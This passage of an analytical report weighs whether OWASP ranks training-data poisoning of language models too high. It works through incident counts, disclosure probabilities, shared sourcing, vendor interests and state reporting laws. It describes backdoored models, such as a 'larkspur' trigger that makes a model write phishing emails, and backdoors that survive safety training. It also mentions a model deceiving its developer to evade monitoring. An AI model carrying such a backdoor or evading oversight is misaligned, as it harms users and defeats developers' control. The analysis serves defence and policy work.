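Of the eleven real cases, four involve malicious model or dataset files, three involve the training data of older systems, and two involve text planted on the web. The remaining two are the Postmark connector and the CNN ratings. The total falls quickly as the definition narrows:

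| Definition | Real cases | Cases in which MITRE reports an effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that people have called poisoning | 11 | 2 (Tay and VirusTotal) |
| Attempts to corrupt data that any model learns from | 5 | 2 |
| The same, for language models, including Tay | 3 | 1 |
| The same, for modern language models only | 2 | 0 |
| Attempts to corrupt alignment data | 0 | 0 |

The anonymous dataset would add one case to each row if someone confirmed that an attacker had planted it and that it contained example answers for fine-tuning. No case in either table involves human preferences or reward signals for a language model. The closest real equivalent is the spammers' false reports to Gmail.

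## Whether few recorded incidents justify a lower rank

No public case of poisoning shows that an attacker changed what a modern language model learned. Yet OWASP ranks poisoning two places above misinformation, even though misinformation is near the top of OWASP's incident data. Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on how likely a real attack is to become public, which nobody has measured. The lack of cases is fairly good evidence against frequent, careless attacks on training data, but it does little to rule out a few careful ones.

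### The argument for a high rank

OWASP wrote in its 2025 entry that a backdoor can make changes to a model "hard to test for and detect". Vectra AI, which sells intrusion-detection tools, says that an injected prompt usually affects one session, whereas a poisoned model can affect every user until its developer retrains it. The attack may also be cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100 and left almost no trace.

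An attack that costs $100, goes unnoticed for a year and affects a model behind thousands of applications could deserve a high rank even if it is very unlikely. The damage is also difficult to repair. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper that OWASP lists among its references, found that backdoors could survive further safety training. According to Vectra AI's summary, training the models against attacks taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor behaviour better.

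Few attacks are both hard to see and harmful to everyone, which weakens this argument. The "larkspur" phishing backdoor is hard to see because it does nothing until someone types the word, which also means most users would never encounter it. A false medical claim could reach many more people, but anyone who checks the model's answers can find it. The main exception is a trigger that occurs naturally in some people's work, like the company file path in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

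The low cost Paxton-Fear describes presumably covers only preparing a poisoned model. An attacker would still have to persuade people to use that model, or poison the training data of a developer those people already trust.

### The argument for a lower rank

Three sources offer reasoning that favours a lower rank for poisoning, though none explicitly says that OWASP should move it down. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, argues that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, which "tells enterprises where to start". Mend.io makes a similar point about misinformation, arguing that the most costly recorded failures have no attacker. The French agency ANSSI considers ordinary cyberattacks more credible than attacks specific to AI.

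The best reason to give more weight to recorded harm is that security budgets are limited, and researchers can think of more plausible attacks than any company can afford to prevent. A manager can learn from past failures how often something goes wrong, what it costs and which fix would have prevented it. A plausible attack with no known victim provides none of this information.

The recent history of AI agents adds some support for a lower rank. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP's 2025 report on agent security catalogued plausible threats, and a year later the new edition cited published software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category. Developers have trained language models on web text for much longer than companies have used agents widely, and researchers have warned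 about poisoning for years. If many attackers found poisoning worthwhile, one might expect someone to have caught a few by now.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because thousands of companies run agents and any of them might notice an attack. Only a few companies train the leading models, and outsiders can't inspect most of their data.

### Why an attack might leave no record

A poisoning attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, decides to disclose it and has somewhere suitable to report it, and each of these steps could fail.

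Ordinary tests are poor at detecting poisoning. Vectra AI points out that the poisoned medical models built by Alber, Yang and colleagues matched clean models on standard benchmarks. The researchers caught 91.9% of harmful content by checking it against a medical database, but testers have no similar database of secret trigger words.

Some attacks would leave other traces. Vectra AI argues that poisoning a company's internal data usually starts with stolen credentials or excessive permissions, and that security teams already monitor for both. This is a reasonable argument about intruders, but it doesn't apply to a dishonest annotator, who already has permission to submit data, or to someone who posts poisoned text on a public website.

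A developer that discovers poisoned preference pairs can delete them, retrain the model and say nothing. Data-breach laws mostly concern stolen personal information, and the newer AI laws in California and New York require reports only of very serious incidents. Some companies disclose attacks voluntarily, as Google did with the attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, but those that fear losing customers have a reason not to.

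Even a willing developer may have nowhere suitable to report the attack. Vulnerability databases work well for cases like LiteLLM, a software package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a version with a backdoor was available for three hours on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. Users could check whether they had installed that version and replace it, but corrupted preference pairs in a private dataset have no version number to check.

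Companies also find more malware than poisoned training data because they have tools to search for malware. Vectra AI cites the security company JFrog, which counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025. Scanners can look for hidden code in model files, but no comparable tool exists for finding an unknown behaviour hidden in a dataset. The record would therefore contain more malware than poisoned training data even if both were equally common.

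Business surveys provide little evidence of how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI found no figure for it in several major reports, including the SANS 2026 AI Survey and Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The 64-page cybersecurity outlook from the World Economic Forum and Accenture doesn't contain the word "poison". A survey with no questions about poisoning is not evidence that it is rare. The survey commissioned by IO did include a question about it, but the resulting 26% figure is hard to believe.

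### What the absence of public cases can show

Suppose each attack on a language model's training data has a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The 5% is an assumption made for illustration, not an estimate. The chance that N attacks produce no public case is then

P(no public case) = 0.95^N.

Twenty attacks would leave no public case about 36% of the time, and 60 attacks about 5% of the time. The results change a great deal with the assumed chance of exposure:

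| Chance that one attack becomes public | No public case after 5 attacks | After 20 attacks | After 60 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

If the 5% figure is about right, the lack of recorded cases is real evidence that there have been few attacks, because it would be about 20 times as likely after two attacks as after 60. At 1%, it would be less than twice as likely, so it would barely help to distinguish between the two possibilities.

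The formula also assumes that each attack is exposed independently of the others, which is doubtful because developers may all miss the same kinds of attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers have a method that exposes half of all attacks, and a 90% chance that they have no working method. Each attack still has a 5% chance of exposure on average, but 60 attacks would now leave no public case about 90% of the time. A reader who is unsure whether anyone can detect poisoning should therefore draw a much weaker conclusion than the table suggests.

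Whether an attack becomes public also depends on the attacker's motives. The activists on r/poison announced what they were doing, whereas someone planting a backdoor for fraud would try to stay hidden. But investigators have more chances to find a backdoor that criminals use every day than one that nobody has triggered. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against heavily used backdoors than against dormant ones.

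### Testing the defence effect

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injection incidents to defenders' efforts. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

For prompt injection, the argument doesn't depend only on the lack of recorded incidents, because the attack has many public demonstrations and many companies pay for defences. But those defences may not explain the low count. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models can't be the main reason for the low count.

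A more plausible reason for the low count is that a fooled model is limited in what it can do, and an injection that reaches nothing valuable is unlikely to become an incident. The databases may instead contain many successful injections under another name, such as a data leak. The count would then be low mainly because of how people file incidents, rather than because of defences.

The argument is much weaker for poisoning. Researchers have shown that poisoning can work, but there is little evidence that developers stop many attempts. Developers filter web text and check annotators' work, though often to improve quality rather than to catch attackers. Carlini and colleagues found that many download tools don't even check hashes. If defences are weak, there are few recorded incidents because either few people attack or few attacks become known.

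The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If a company's defences are stopping attacks, it should keep paying for them. If attacks are going unnoticed, it should spend more on detecting them, and if hardly anyone is attacking, it can probably spend the money elsewhere.

Used carelessly, the defence effect could justify a high rank for any risk, however few its incidents, because the low count could always be credited to working defences. Anyone who uses it to rank poisoning high should be able to point to blocked attempts, since defenders usually see the attacks they stop. Google could do this for Gmail's spam filter, but no developer in the cases that OWASP, NIST and MITRE cite has published a count of blocked attempts to poison a language model's training data.

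If strong defences explain the lack of cases at the largest AI companies, confirmed attacks should start to appear among small developers who fine-tune models on unvetted public datasets, since these developers probably check their data less thoroughly. The anonymous claim about a poisoned Hugging Face dataset would be such a case, but nobody has verified it.

OWASP could also state in advance what evidence would lead it to lower the rank. For example, it could commit to reducing its allowance for unrecorded incidents if neither two more years of records nor audits designed to find poisoning revealed any cases.

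### Whether agreement among the documents adds support

OWASP, NIST, MITRE and the national agencies all treat poisoning as a serious threat. But they share much of their evidence and often refer to one another, so their agreement supports a high rank less strongly than separate judgments would.

OWASP's 2025 entry cites the ATLAS case study on Tay. A Japanese translation of the entry shows that it also links to an ATLAS technique for backdoors and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Invicti reports that for 2026, OWASP moved these links to an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks. Three come from MITRE, two from NIST, one from the Cloud Security Alliance and three from OWASP. The mappings help readers find related advice but add no evidence about how likely or harmful a risk is.

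The Australian-led supply-chain guidance also uses NIST's codes for poisoning and refers readers to OWASP's list for advice on language models. Security companies repeat the same material. Check Point's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, for example, closely follows OWASP's entry in warning that a poisoned model may seem to work normally at first.

Future standards may be less independent of OWASP than they look. The OWASP AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to a European standard for the AI Act, according to its *AI Security Overview*. If the finished standards describe poisoning as OWASP does, part of the reason may be that OWASP contributors wrote the text.

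Tracing the documents back to their evidence leaves a short list:

| Underlying evidence | Who uses it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | OWASP, NIST, MITRE and the Australian Signals Directorate | Users corrupted an older chatbot |
| Carlini and colleagues' work on web datasets | OWASP, MITRE, the NSA and the NCSC | Outsiders could have altered parts of the data |
| Other experiments on language models | OWASP and NIST | Poisoned data can change a model's behaviour |
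| The practitioners' vote | OWASP | Security practitioners are concerned |
| 6,639 classified incidents | OWASP | How often people report poisoning, if OWASP publishes the count |

Experiments by several research teams, using different models and methods, provide good independent support for the claim that poisoning can work. The documents contain much less evidence about how often it happens, mainly OWASP's vote and incident records and ANSSI's separate judgement.

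### Commercial interests

Many people who work on these lists also work for companies that sell AI security. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In September 2026, OWASP announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors of its generative AI project. The project also runs a directory of security products.

None of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly. People who sell defences often see more attacks than their customers do, and OWASP announced the new sponsors about a month after publishing the list. It's also unclear whether a commercial bias would raise or lower poisoning's rank. Executives from five security companies comment on the project or the list in OWASP's announcement, and all five talk about agents but none mentions poisoning. If commercial interests affected the vote, they could just as easily have helped excessive agency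 overtake poisoning.

Companies tend to recommend what they sell. Vectra AI advises security teams to watch who can write to their data, which suits its intrusion-detection products. Mend.io argues that a company independent of the model's developer should check the model's work, and it offers that service. Both recommendations may be right, but they need support from independent sources. Model developers have an interest too, since they could lose customers by admitting that someone poisoned their data.

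OWASP could largely settle the question by publishing the vote broken down by type of employer. If security vendors, model developers and companies that only use AI all ranked poisoning about the same, there would be little reason to worry about the vendors' influence.

### What evidence would move the rank

OWASP could first publish its count of poisoning incidents, with poisoned training data listed separately from malicious model files and poisoned document stores. Two hundred confirmed cases of poisoned training data would make the argument for a higher rank much stronger, but if there were only two, OWASP would have to explain more clearly why practitioners' concern should outweigh the low count.

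A low incident count would mean more if researchers also searched for poison directly. Suppose auditors chose 60 public fine-tuning datasets at random and checked them with a method that had found 80% of poisoned datasets in trials. If they found no poison, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of such datasets were poisoned. This would be much better evidence than a lack of news reports, because the auditors would know how often their method works. But the conclusion would apply only to the kinds of poison they had tested for.

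Developers could also offer bounties to outsiders who get harmless, marked examples through the developers' normal data checks. They would need to publish the number of attempts as well as successes, because an unclaimed prize is weak evidence if only five people tried. Poisoning a leading model would look less likely if hundreds of skilled people failed, but many successes with few resources would give practitioners a good reason to rank it higher, even without a known criminal attack.

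### Whether state laws would require a report

New laws in California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law, gives a four-part definition. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses the same one. It doesn't mention poisoned data, so an attack would count only if its effects met one of the four conditions:

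| Condition | Would poisoning qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury | Doubtful, because the developer itself ran the training that changed the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Only in an extreme case |
| The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury | Only if the poison led to this |
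| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Possibly, if a backdoor taught it to do so |

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of a few listed ways, such as committing theft without meaningful human oversight. According to a California State Assembly analysis and the New York text, a fall in the developer's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion.

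The "larkspur" backdoor would almost certainly fall outside the definition. Criminals would request the phishing emails, so the model wouldn't be acting without human involvement, and one fraud is very unlikely to cost $1 billion. A developer that found the poisoned pairs before training would have nothing to report either, although a count of such discoveries would be especially useful for judging how often people try to poison training data.

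Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes many smaller models built on public datasets. California encourages developers to report incidents involving other general-purpose models but doesn't require it. Both states also require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, but neither law sets an equivalent requirement for training data.

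If poisoning caused a reportable incident, officials would hear about it quickly. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. New York's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

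The public would learn much less, because both states exempt individual reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Reports must include the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but need not state its cause. If poisoned data led a model to injure someone, a summary might therefore list the incident only as a loss of control. The states could make the summaries more useful by asking developers whether they suspect poisoned data and publishing the number of suspected cases each year.
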